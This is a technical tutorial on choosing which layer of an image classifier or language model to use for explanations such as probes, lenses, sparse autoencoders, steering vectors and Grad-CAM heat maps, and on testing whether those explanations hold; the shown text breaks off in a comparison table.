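# Choosing a neural network layer to explain a model from, and testing whether the explanation holds

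## What it means to explain a model from one of its layers

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers, called its activations, from the numbers the previous layer produced. In an image classifier, a layer's activations form a grid, and in a language model they form one long vector for each piece of text. A large network produces too many activations for anyone to inspect, so researchers usually pick one layer to explain its behaviour from. The explanation may be a heat map of the parts of a photograph that drove the label, a small classifier that detects the tense of a sentence, a dictionary of features, or a direction that researchers add to the activations to make the model's answers more altruistic.

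The choice of layer affects the result. A property that is easy to detect at one layer can be nearly undetectable at another, and an edit to the activations that changes the output when made halfway through the network can have no effect when made near the start.

### How an input passes through the layers

For a long time, most image classifiers were convolutional networks. ResNet-50, a common test case, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the grid. At every position, each filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers under it, and the network then applies a simple function, usually ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Each filter produces its own map, or channel. In deeper layers, the grid is smaller and there are more channels. ResNet-50 has 28 by 28 positions with 512 channels partway through, then 14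 by 14 with 1,024, and at the end 7 by 7 with 2,048. Each of the 49 positions in the final grid corresponds to a patch of the image at least 32 pixels wide. The network then averages each channel over these positions, and a linear classifier converts the averages into a probability for each class.

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, starts by splitting text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looking up a vector for each. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, so the vector for "it" can include information about an earlier noun, and a feed-forward computation transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary.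 The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Vision transformers process patches of an image in much the same way.

Because every layer adds, the activation after $L$ layers is a sum:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} f_l(x_{l-1})$$

Here $x_0$ is the vector that the model looked up for the token, and $f_l(x_{l-1})$ is the combined contribution of layer $l$'s attention and feed-forward parts. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running sum the residual stream. They also pointed out that information added by a layer stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. This makes single layers convenient to study, but information that a researcher finds at layer 30 may have been added at layer 5 and play no further part in the computation.

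The sum is older than the transformer. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) derived it for image classifiers with shortcut connections. They contrasted it with plain networks, where an activation is a long product of matrices if we ignore the nonlinear steps. For the original ResNets the sum is only approximate, because a ReLU follows each addition and the shortcut is not a simple copy at the few places where the grid changes size.

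Networks have different numbers of layers, so layer numbers are hard to compare between them. Relative depth, the layer's position divided by the number of layers ($l/L$), is easier to compare. For example, layer 8 of 80 is at 0.10 and layer 20 of 28 is at 0.71. "Early", "middle" and "late" roughly mean the first, second and last third, though the boundaries vary between papers. Even relative depth is only a rough guide. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, 2025) fixed a layer in a small model and searched a larger model of the same family for the layer with the most strongly correlated activations. Layer 20 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B matched layer 33 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B, at almost the same relative depth (0.77 and 0.79), but layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2 small matched layer 10 of 24 in GPT-2 medium (0.50 and 0.42). Some papers also count from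 zero, or record the activation before the layer's computation instead of after it, so the same number can refer to neighbouring layers in different papers.

### Probes, lenses, dictionaries and steering vectors

The simplest tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that takes the activations of one layer as its input:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W x_l + b)$$

To train a probe, researchers freeze the network, record $x_l$ for a set of labelled examples and train only $W$ and $b$. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points of a machine. In ResNet-50, they trained a probe after each of the 16 residual units to predict the class of the image. The error fell from 94% after the first unit to 31% after the last, and rarely rose from one unit to the next.

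Deeper layers can make information about the image easier for a linear classifier to use, but they cannot add any, because the pixels already contain all there is to know about, say, whether a lion is present. A probe also needs a baseline. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the random weights of an untrained network already reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

The logit lens needs no training. It takes the activation of an intermediate layer and applies the model's own final step to it, as if all the remaining layers contributed nothing:

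$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(x_l) = W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}(x_l)$$

$W_U$ is the unembedding and Norm is the final normalisation. Given "The capital of France is", the lens might rank "Paris" first at layer 20 of a 30-layer model, which would suggest that the prediction had largely formed by then. The lens works tolerably on GPT-2 and badly on several other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token was often just the input token. One reason is that the same feature can have different directions at different depths, so $W_U$ decodes the earlier activations incorrectly.

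Their remedy, the tuned lens, trains a correction for every layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(x_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l x_l + b_l)$$

Only the matrix $A_l$ and the vector $b_l$ are trained, and their target is the model's own final prediction. If the target were the correct next word, the lens could learn things that the model had not. The Jacobian lens, a refinement from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), has no trained correction. It measures how a small change at layer $l$ alters the final residual stream at the current position and later ones. It averages this over a thousand prompts into a matrix $J_l$ and computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U \, \mathrm{Norm}(J_l x_l))$. The result is a list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce now or later, whereas the tuned lens approximates only the model's prediction of the next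 word.

A probe answers a question that the researcher thought of beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find the features without one. In the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns the activation into a list of feature strengths, and the decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, the columns of $W_{dec}$. The list is much longer than the activation itself. Chen and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions. A typical training loss, which *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) writes out, combines accuracy with a penalty on active features:

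$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert W_{dec,i} \rVert_2$$

Because of the penalty, only a few features are active on any one token. For the word "bridge" in a text about San Francisco, there might be one for bridges, one for the city and one for nouns. The reconstruction is never perfect, so an SAE explains $\hat{x}$ but not the difference between $\hat{x}$ and $x$. An SAE is also not necessarily better than simpler methods at detecting a known property. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which SAE features did not consistently beat simple linear baselines on probing tasks.

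Steering vectors serve to change the model. The common recipe takes the difference between two averages:

$$v_l = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \left( P_i^{(l)} - N_i^{(l)} \right), \qquad x_l \leftarrow x_l + \alpha v_l$$

$P_i$ and $N_i$ are activations at layer $l$ for examples with and without some trait, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) applies this method to altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B. Another model rated the responses from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. They subtracted the activations and focused on layer 20 of 28. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes two variants. One uses a single pair of prompts and adds the vector at one token position. The other replaces the average with the first principal component of the differences, which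 is the direction along which they vary most.

### Readable, used, steerable

When researchers say that a layer "supports interpretation", they can mean that a property is readable there, so a probe or lens can recover it from the activations. They can also mean that the model uses the property, so removing it changes the output. Or they can mean that the layer is steerable, so pushing its activations along the property's direction changes behaviour in the expected way. These claims need different evidence, and much confusion comes from offering evidence of readability for all three.

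In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed that a model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can read from its activations. They studied BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the surrounding text. They trained a probe to detect a grammatical property from BERT's final activations, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what remained. They repeated this until a new probe did no better than guessing the most frequent answer. Then they used the remaining activations to produce BERT's word predictions. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

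| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, intact | Property removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |

The probe identifies phrase starts with accuracy well above the 59% that constant guessing would give, yet BERT predicts words just as well after that information is removed. The probe identifies part of speech about as well, but removing that information severely harms BERT's predictions, far more than removing 585 random directions does. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from removal. However, the procedure removes only what a linear probe can find, and in a second experiment, where BERT had to guess hidden words, removing phrase boundaries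 lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. Elazar and colleagues also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, in which case the information in the final layer is left over from that use.

A network can carry information that it does not need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still recovered tense with about 80% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did no better on models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the signal came from the pretrained word vectors that training started with. When training started with random vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to just over 60%.

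Both studies used networks that are tiny by current standards, but the gap also appears in a much larger one. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) gave the 80-layer Llama-3.3-70B dialogues in which it had to infer how expert its partner was. Probes distinguished four levels of expertise best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% by chance, and their accuracy fell to near chance by layer 40. The researchers then added the difference in activations between an expert and a novice partner at various layers. On a scale where 1 means that the whole difference reaches the last layer, the effect was 0.01 from layer 8, 0.86 from layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40. Some of that rise would be expected for any property, because a later edit passes through fewer layers before the measurement. But late edits also changed about one in three of the model's five most likely next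 tokens, while edits at layer 8 changed almost none. The evidence comes from one model and 28 synthetic dialogues.

A model can also use a property in a layer where the property is hard to read. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in vision transformers trained to count objects. In the middle layers, changing the patches that contained objects affected the answer, although probes recovered the count from those patches only weakly. In the final layers, probes read the count well from the same patches, but changing them no longer affected the answer.

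Whether a property is steerable is also a separate question. A strong enough push along almost any direction will disturb the output, so a change in behaviour does not prove that the model normally relies on that direction. And if a model spreads a property over several directions, pushing along one of them may do nothing. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) finds that in Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, a probe with access to all 4,096 dimensions separates the tasks under study at every layer, so the probe does not help in choosing a layer. An intervention along a single direction, however, has its largest effect at layer 5. The paper also finds that in part of another model, BAGEL, the property is readable at particular layers but the single-direction intervention has no effect.

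Even at the right layer, the direction that best decodes a property may not be the one that affects the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks a probe for true and false statements into SAE features and removes some of them. Removing features chosen by taking their activation statistics into account flipped the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing those closest to the probe's direction.

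### Robust layers and stable explanations

Robustness and stability are also easy to confuse. Robustness is a property of the model. If deleting layer 30 barely changes accuracy, the model is robust to the loss of that layer. Stability is a property of the explanation, which is stable if it stays much the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the random seed of the probe or the sample of training sentences. Neither implies the other. A model may be robust to the loss of a layer even though two SAEs trained on that layer disagree about its features, and it may lose most of its accuracy without a layer that gives the same probe result every time.

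Okamoto and Sarti's results were partly stable. Expertise was most readable in the early layers throughout the dialogue, but with only 56 instances they could not reliably identify the single best combination of layer and dialogue turn. The finding about early layers is therefore more stable than the choice of layer 8. Even a stable explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not match what the model computes. For example, a probe for phrase starts in BERT could score 85% with every seed and would still describe something that the model does not need for its final word prediction.

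The practical work follows from these distinctions and starts with the purpose of the explanation, because a heat map for an image classifier, a probe on a language model and a steering vector call for different layers. The researcher then measures how much the model depends on a candidate layer, usually by ablation (removing or replacing a component and recording what changes), and judges what a deletion result can prove. The next step is to check that the explanation is stable in the unchanged model, since an explanation that changes with the random seed cannot serve as a baseline for later comparisons. After that, the researcher can fine-tune the model, see which depths have changed and test the old probes and dictionaries again. Applying the layer choice to a different architecture comes last, because even the correspondence between layers is uncertain there.

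## Choosing a layer in an image classifier

Researchers often explain an image classifier with a heat map over the picture, usually computed from the last convolutional layer. Class information gets easier to use with depth, as Alain and Bengio's probes showed in ResNet-50, but the activations show where features are in the image only while they form a grid. After the last convolutional layer, ResNet-50 and similar networks average each channel over the grid. Others feed the grid into fully connected layers, where every output depends on every position. For this reason, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, expected the last convolutional layers to offer the best balance between class-level content and spatial detail.

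The drawback is that the map is coarse. Even in VGG-16, an older classifier whose final grid is finer than ResNet-50's, the map has only 14 by 14 cells. When Selvaraju and colleagues used their maps as a starting point for outlining objects, the maps missed some bicycles, perhaps because the grid was too coarse for such thin shapes.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM grew out of class activation mapping (CAM), which works only for networks that end as ResNet-50 does. Leaving out a constant, the score for class $c$ in such a network is

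$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

Here $A_{ij}^k$ is the activation of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of cells, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects channel $k$ to the class. Since the score is a sum, we can add up the channels within each cell first. The result, $\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$, is the cell's contribution to the score apart from the factor $1/Z$. CAM displays these values as a heat map.

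A network with a different ending needs a new final section and retraining before CAM can explain it. For VGG-16, this change raised the classification error from 30.4% to 33.4%. Grad-CAM leaves the network alone and uses gradients in place of the weights:

1. Run the image through the network and take the raw score $y^c$ for the class, before the softmax.
2. Compute the gradient $\partial y^c / \partial A_{ij}^k$ for every cell of every channel. It measures how much the score would change if that activation rose slightly.
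3. Average the gradients of each channel over the grid to get one weight per channel:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

4. Add up the channels with these weights and set negative values to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and lay it over the picture.

The ReLU in step 4 keeps only the regions that count in favour of the class. Without it, a box drawn from the map failed to locate the object in 75.0% of images, compared with 59.7% with it.

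Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the class score changes. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation with occlusion was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM, and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, a pixel-level method. Grad-CAM agreed with occlusion most closely, but the agreement was still weak.

"The last convolutional layer" can also refer to several outputs. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) studied a question-answering network whose last convolutional block has a convolution, a ReLU and a normalisation step. They tried Grad-CAM on the output of each, whereas Selvaraju and colleagues had used the ReLU output. For some inputs the map was zero everywhere. Anyone reporting a Grad-CAM result should therefore name the exact output as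 well as the layer.

### What happens at shallower layers

To test their choice of layer, Selvaraju and colleagues computed maps for the class "tiger cat" at different convolutional layers of VGG-16 and the older AlexNet. The best-looking maps usually came from the deepest convolutional layer, and maps from layers closer to the input located the cat progressively less well. The researchers think this is because a cell in a shallow layer receives information from only a small part of the image, so it responds to local features such as edges and not to whole animals.

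In a 200-layer ResNet, the decline was less even. Neighbouring layers mostly gave similar maps, and the whole last group of residual blocks located the cat and the dog correctly. Grad-CAM failed in earlier groups, where the grid has a different size. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 showed similar trends. So in ResNet-50, moving back one block within the 7 by 7 stage should matter much less than moving back into the 14 by 14 stage.

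This is weak evidence for such a common default, because the researchers judged the maps by eye on a handful of pictures and did not calculate a localisation score for each layer. The result is still plausible. Arras and colleagues point out that an image classifier detects the same features whatever the class, and that only the final linear layer combines them into class scores. For example, a channel that detects stripes responds to tiger cats, zebras and deckchairs.

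Grad-CAM itself may add to the decline. It gives each channel one weight for the whole image, but in a shallow layer the same edge may count towards the class in one place and against it in another. The averaging in step 3 removes that difference and can cause errors even at the last layer.

### A worked example

Take a last convolutional layer with two channels on a 2 by 2 grid. Let the activations be

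$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 3 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the gradients of the class score

$$G^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM averages each gradient grid, which gives the weights $2/4 = 0.5$ and $-1/4 = -0.25$. The map is then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\left(0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2\right) = \mathrm{ReLU}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.75 \\ -0.25 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

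The heatmap peaks in the lower-right cell, even though both gradients there are zero and a small change in that cell's activations would therefore not affect the score. The peak appears because channel 1 has its largest activation there, and averaging the gradients applies the upper-left gradient to the whole grid.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed a simple remedy. HiResCAM skips the average and multiplies gradients and activations cell by cell before adding up the channels:

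$$\sum_k G^k \odot A^k = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This map marks only the upper left. To see which map is right, suppose that the network passes the grid into one fully connected layer. The gradients are then that layer's weights, and the class score is $2 \times 1 + (-1) \times 0 + b = 2 + b$, where $b$ is a constant that does not depend on the image. The 2 comes entirely from the upper-left cell, so changing the lower-right activation from 2 to 0 does not affect the score, but changing the upper-left activation of channel 1 from 1 to 0 lowers it to $b$. HiResCAM therefore reflects the score here, while Grad-CAM highlights a cell that contributes nothing to it.

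The guarantee depends on how the network ends, and it covers only the last convolutional layer:

| After the last convolutional layer | Examples | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, then one fully connected layer | ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet | Same map as CAM | Same map as CAM |
| One fully connected layer, no averaging | Modified ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 | Can mark cells that do not raise the score | Marks exactly the cells that raise the score |
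| Several fully connected layers | AlexNet, VGG-16 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The example above could not come from an ordinary ResNet-50. That network averages each channel over the grid, which gives every cell of a channel the same gradient, so step 3 changes nothing and the two methods agree once their maps are scaled to the same range. In a network with several fully connected layers, the gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and multiplying it by the activation may not give the cell's true contribution. The same problem arises at any earlier layer. Applied to the pixels, HiResCAM becomes gradient times input, a known method whose maps are too noisy to tell one class from another.

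Even where the guarantee holds, it applies to the cells of the last grid, not to pixels. A cell usually draws on a wider area of the image than the patch beneath it, and the enlarged heat map does not show this.

Draelos and Carin measured how far the maps in their modified networks were from the true contributions. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on the class and the network. HiResCAM's was zero, which follows from the proof rather than the experiment. In 250 side-by-side comparisons, crowdworkers found Grad-CAM's maps larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines in both networks (31.8% against 29.1% in the ResNet). A map can therefore cover the object better even though it represents the computation less accurately. Grad-CAM also passes the weight-randomisation test,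 so passing that test does not rule out this error.

### When another layer serves better

Whole-object heat maps are of little use when every image shows the same kind of object. Ecologists who track giraffes, for example, need to know whether two photographs show the same individual, and a map that covers the whole flank does not help them compare patch patterns. *Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (Shrack, Haucke and colleagues, 2025) introduces PAIR-X for this task, a method that explains networks that score the similarity of two images instead of assigning a class.

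PAIR-X takes the activations of a chosen layer for both photographs and treats each grid cell as a description of one spot. It pairs two cells if each is the other's closest match. It then estimates how much each cell contributed to the similarity score and scores each pair by multiplying the contributions of its two cells. It keeps the highest-scoring pairs, 20 in the published figures. Finally, it traces each pair back to the pixels and gives it a colour, so the user can see which patches on the two giraffes correspond.

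Shrack and colleagues found that layers near the middle of the network generally gave the most useful pictures, although the best layer varied between datasets. Their two numerical scores usually favoured later layers. The geometric score is higher when PAIR-X's pairs fit a separate matching program's estimate of how the first image must shift and tilt to line up with the second. The other score, coverage, is the share of the total contribution that lies in matched cells.

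Neither score rewards small, precise regions. The researchers attribute the better scores of late layers to each cell drawing on more of the surrounding image, which makes it less likely to match a patch on the neck with a similar patch on the leg. But this wider view also makes it harder for a person to see which detail produced the match, so late layers can score better even if people find middle layers clearer. The case for middle layers still rests only on how the explanations look. The three giraffe experts whom the researchers interviewed found PAIR-X more helpful than a Grad-CAM variant, but they compared methods, not layers.

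Another reason to look beyond the last layer is to find out which concepts a network has learned. David Bau and colleagues published an early method for this, Network Dissection, in 2017. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) describes it as measuring how closely a neuron's activations match concepts from a fixed, labelled list. The number of concept detectors found at each depth therefore depends on the list. If it contains many objects and few textures, a late layer can seem richer in concepts than an early one only because the list lacks names for what the early channels detect.

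SAEs need no such list, but someone still has to judge whether their features make sense. Chiaburu and colleagues trained SAEs on the final layer and several intermediate layers of three vision transformers, and they compared several ways of scoring the features. One was the monosemanticity score, which is high when the images that activate a feature resemble one another:

$$MS_k = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{l \neq i} a_i a_l S_{il}$$

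Here $a_i$ is the strength of feature $k$ on image $i$, scaled from 0 to 1, and $S_{il}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $l$, computed with another vision model.

Another measure was the autointerpretability score, which tests whether a description of the feature can predict its behaviour. A model captions each patch of an image divided into a 4 by 4 grid. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate the feature, and writes a one-sentence explanation. It then uses the explanation to predict the activations on ten other images, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

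The two scores showed no clear correlation over 27 combinations of vision model, dataset and type of SAE, which is less surprising given that they measure different things. For example, a feature might detect water in pictures of ducks, harbours and swimming pools. These pictures differ overall, which lowers the feature's monosemanticity score, but the word "water" predicts its activations well.

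The monosemanticity formula also favours features that are active often, because it divides by the number of all image pairs rather than only those that activate the feature. In a set of 100 images, a feature that is fully active on ten identical pictures and inactive on the rest scores $90/9{,}900$, or about 0.009. One that is fully active on 50 loosely related pictures with an average similarity of 0.3 scores about 0.074, eight times as much. The published results fit this pattern. For every vision model and dataset, the type of SAE with the most active features had the highest monosemanticity score, and the type with the fewest had the lowest. The type with the fewest active features ranked first on autointerpretability in six of the nine cases.

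A layer could therefore rank first on monosemanticity because its features are active more often rather than because they are easier to name. The autointerpretability score also has weaknesses, since it depends on the captions and the evidence that it agrees with human judgement comes from only 14 images and two features (correlation 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

### Matching the layer to the purpose

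The last convolutional layer is the right place to start when locating the evidence for a class. CAM is enough in a standard ResNet, but HiResCAM is safer in a network with one fully connected layer and no averaging. A correct map may fall outside the object. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers balanced the pictures by gender, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

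For the same reason, overlap with the object is a poor way to choose between layers. A classifier may recognise a cow partly by the grass, and a faithful map would then include the grass. Arras and colleagues avoid this problem with artificial scenes in which several shapes stand on a plain grey surface. The network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", so the relevant object is known in advance. One of their scores is the share of the heat map's total value that falls on that object:

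$$\text{Mass accuracy} = \frac{R_{\text{within}}}{R_{\text{total}}}$$

A researcher could compute this for each candidate layer, but the best layer in a network trained on artificial scenes may not be the best in one that classifies photographs.

To compare fine details, it makes sense to start near the middle and inspect a few layers on image pairs from the actual task. If a program will flag doubtful matches without showing them to anyone, the later layers are also worth testing, since they did better on the numerical scores. The details also have to be local. Among giraffe pairs that the network rated as equally similar, PAIR-X's scores clearly separated correct matches from incorrect ones. The scores barely separated them for dogs, because PAIR-X also matched the eyes and noses of different dogs.

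No single layer is a safe default for naming concepts. A researcher can train SAEs of the same type and size on several layers, keep the share of active features equal, and compare how well descriptions predict activations on new images. Shuffling the captions is a useful control, and in one of Chiaburu and colleagues' set-ups it reduced the autointerpretability score from 0.35 to about zero. Their score covers at most the 200 features with the highest average activation out of 12,288, so a layer can score well even if most of its dictionary has no clear meaning.

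## Choosing a layer to read information from a language model

In an image classifier, the grid shrinks with depth, which gives researchers a reason to prefer certain layers before running any experiment. In a transformer, every layer outputs a vector of the same length for each token, so the output size doesn't help them choose. They therefore usually train the same kind of probe on every layer and keep the layer whose probe does best on new examples. This sweep takes little compute, but it is easy to read too much into which layer does best.

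### Running a probe sweep

Suppose a company has 2,000 customer messages, labelled as complaints or not, and wants to detect complaints from the activations of a 32-layer model.

1. Split the messages into training, validation and test sets. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, a study of models that answer questions about images, used 80%, 10% and 10%. They kept all questions about one image, and all noisy copies of it, in the same set. With text, paraphrases and messages built from one template should stay together, or the probe can score well by recognising near-copies.
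2. Run each message through the model and save the activation of every layer at the same token position. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, used the last token, because in a model that reads from left to right only the last position has access to the whole text.
3. Train one linear probe per layer on the training set. Scale the activations first, and choose the penalty on large weights separately for each layer by cross-validation. The penalty matters because an activation may have 4,096 dimensions, and with only 1,600 training messages a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones.
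4. Score all 32 probes on the validation set and choose a layer.
5. Score the chosen probe once on the test set and report that figure.

### How much of the lead is luck

If the probe classifies 85% of the 200 test messages correctly, the standard error of that figure is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{200}} \approx 0.025$$

or 2.5 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 90%. Getting the standard error down to one point would take about 1,275 test messages.

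Choosing the layer with the highest validation score also tends to overstate accuracy. Suppose all 32 probes have a true accuracy of 85%. If their errors on the validation set were independent, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high, at about 90%. The real inflation is smaller, because the probes are all scored on the same messages and neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes. But even if the 32 layers behaved like only five independent ones, the highest score would be about three points too high on average. Reporting accuracy on the test set removes this inflation, but does not show that the chosen layer is the best one.

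To compare two layers, it helps to look at the individual messages. Say the probe at layer 14 gets 172 of 200 right (86%) and the probe at layer 20 gets 164 (82%). Treated as two separate samples, the scores differ by 4 points with a standard error of 3.7, which is no evidence of anything. But both probes classified the same messages:

| | Layer 20 right | Layer 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 14 right | 162 | 10 |
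| Layer 14 wrong | 2 | 26 |

McNemar's test uses only the 12 messages on which the two probes disagree. If the layers were equally good, either probe would be equally likely to be correct on each of these messages, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would occur about 4% of the time. If the probes had disagreed on 36 messages, split 22 to 14, the gap in accuracy would still be 4 points, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 24% of the time.

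A result at the 4% level means little if it is one of 31 comparisons between the best layer and every other layer. A simple correction divides the usual 5% threshold by 31, which leaves 0.16%. A better approach is to pick two candidate layers on the validation set and compare only those two on the test set. Often the data will support a range, such as layers 12 to 20, but no single layer within it. Repeating the training with several random seeds, as Cheng and colleagues did with five, shows how much the probe varies, but not how much the result depends on which messages are in the test set.

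### Middle layers against the last layer

Many applications use the last layer's activations to represent a text, for example to search or group documents. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the last layer is the best choice. They represented texts with each layer's output and scored each layer on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark: ten on classification, nine on sentence similarity, six on clustering, four on reranking search results, and three on judging whether two texts match.

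Skean and colleagues tested models including Pythia and Llama 3, which predict the next token, and BERT, which fills in hidden words. They also tested Mamba, which carries information along the text in a running state instead of using attention, and versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had converted to read in both directions. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

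Part of such a gain comes from comparing the best of many layers with one fixed layer, although averaging over 32 tasks reduces the effect of luck. The gain also depends on the type of task. In this benchmark, only the classification tasks train a classifier on the representations. The other 22 tasks compare the vectors more or less directly, so task-irrelevant information in the last layer, such as details of the next token, distorts the comparison. A trained probe can learn to ignore that information, so the middle layers' advantage may be smaller than the headline figure for someone who trains a probe.

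To explain the pattern, Skean and colleagues measured how widely the activations spread at each layer. They put the vectors of all tokens in a text into a matrix $Z$, one row per token, and computed the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K = ZZ^\top$. Each eigenvalue, divided by the total, is the share of the vectors' overall size that lies along one direction. The entropy of these shares is

$$S_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \log \sum_i \left( \frac{\lambda_i}{\mathrm{tr}(K)} \right)^{\alpha}$$

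They mostly used the limit $\alpha \to 1$, which gives the Shannon entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ for shares $p_i$. If four directions have equal shares, the entropy is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$. If one direction has 97% and three others have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.17. The exponential of the entropy works as a count of the directions in use, 4 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

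Pythia's entropy drops sharply in the middle layers. Skean and colleagues call this compression and suggest that the model discards detail there and keeps what matters. In models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the drop was deeper in larger models and deepened during training, while the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase. The researchers also measured entropy after each step within a layer and found most of the drop where the layer adds its result to the residual stream. Texts with many repeated tokens had especially low entropy in the middle layers, whereas random tokens raised entropy mainly in the first few.

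However, entropy can be low even when the model has discarded nothing. If a text has 20 tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the count of directions, which is the exponential of the entropy, is 20. If one vector is ten times as long as the others, the count falls to about 2.5, even though the other 19 are unchanged. Transformers often give the first token a very long vector, so unless the vectors are first scaled to equal length, a drop in entropy may reflect one unusual token. The preprint also states that effective rank, a related count based on singular values, can never exceed the exponential of this entropy, but this is incorrect for the definition used in its proof. For singular values of 2 and 1, the effective rank is 1.89 and the exponential of the entropy is 1.65.

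The pattern also differs between types of model:

| Model | Trained to | Entropy by depth | Best layers to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Predict the next token | Deep dip in the middle | Around the middle |
| Mamba | Predict the next token | Unclear | Intermediate |
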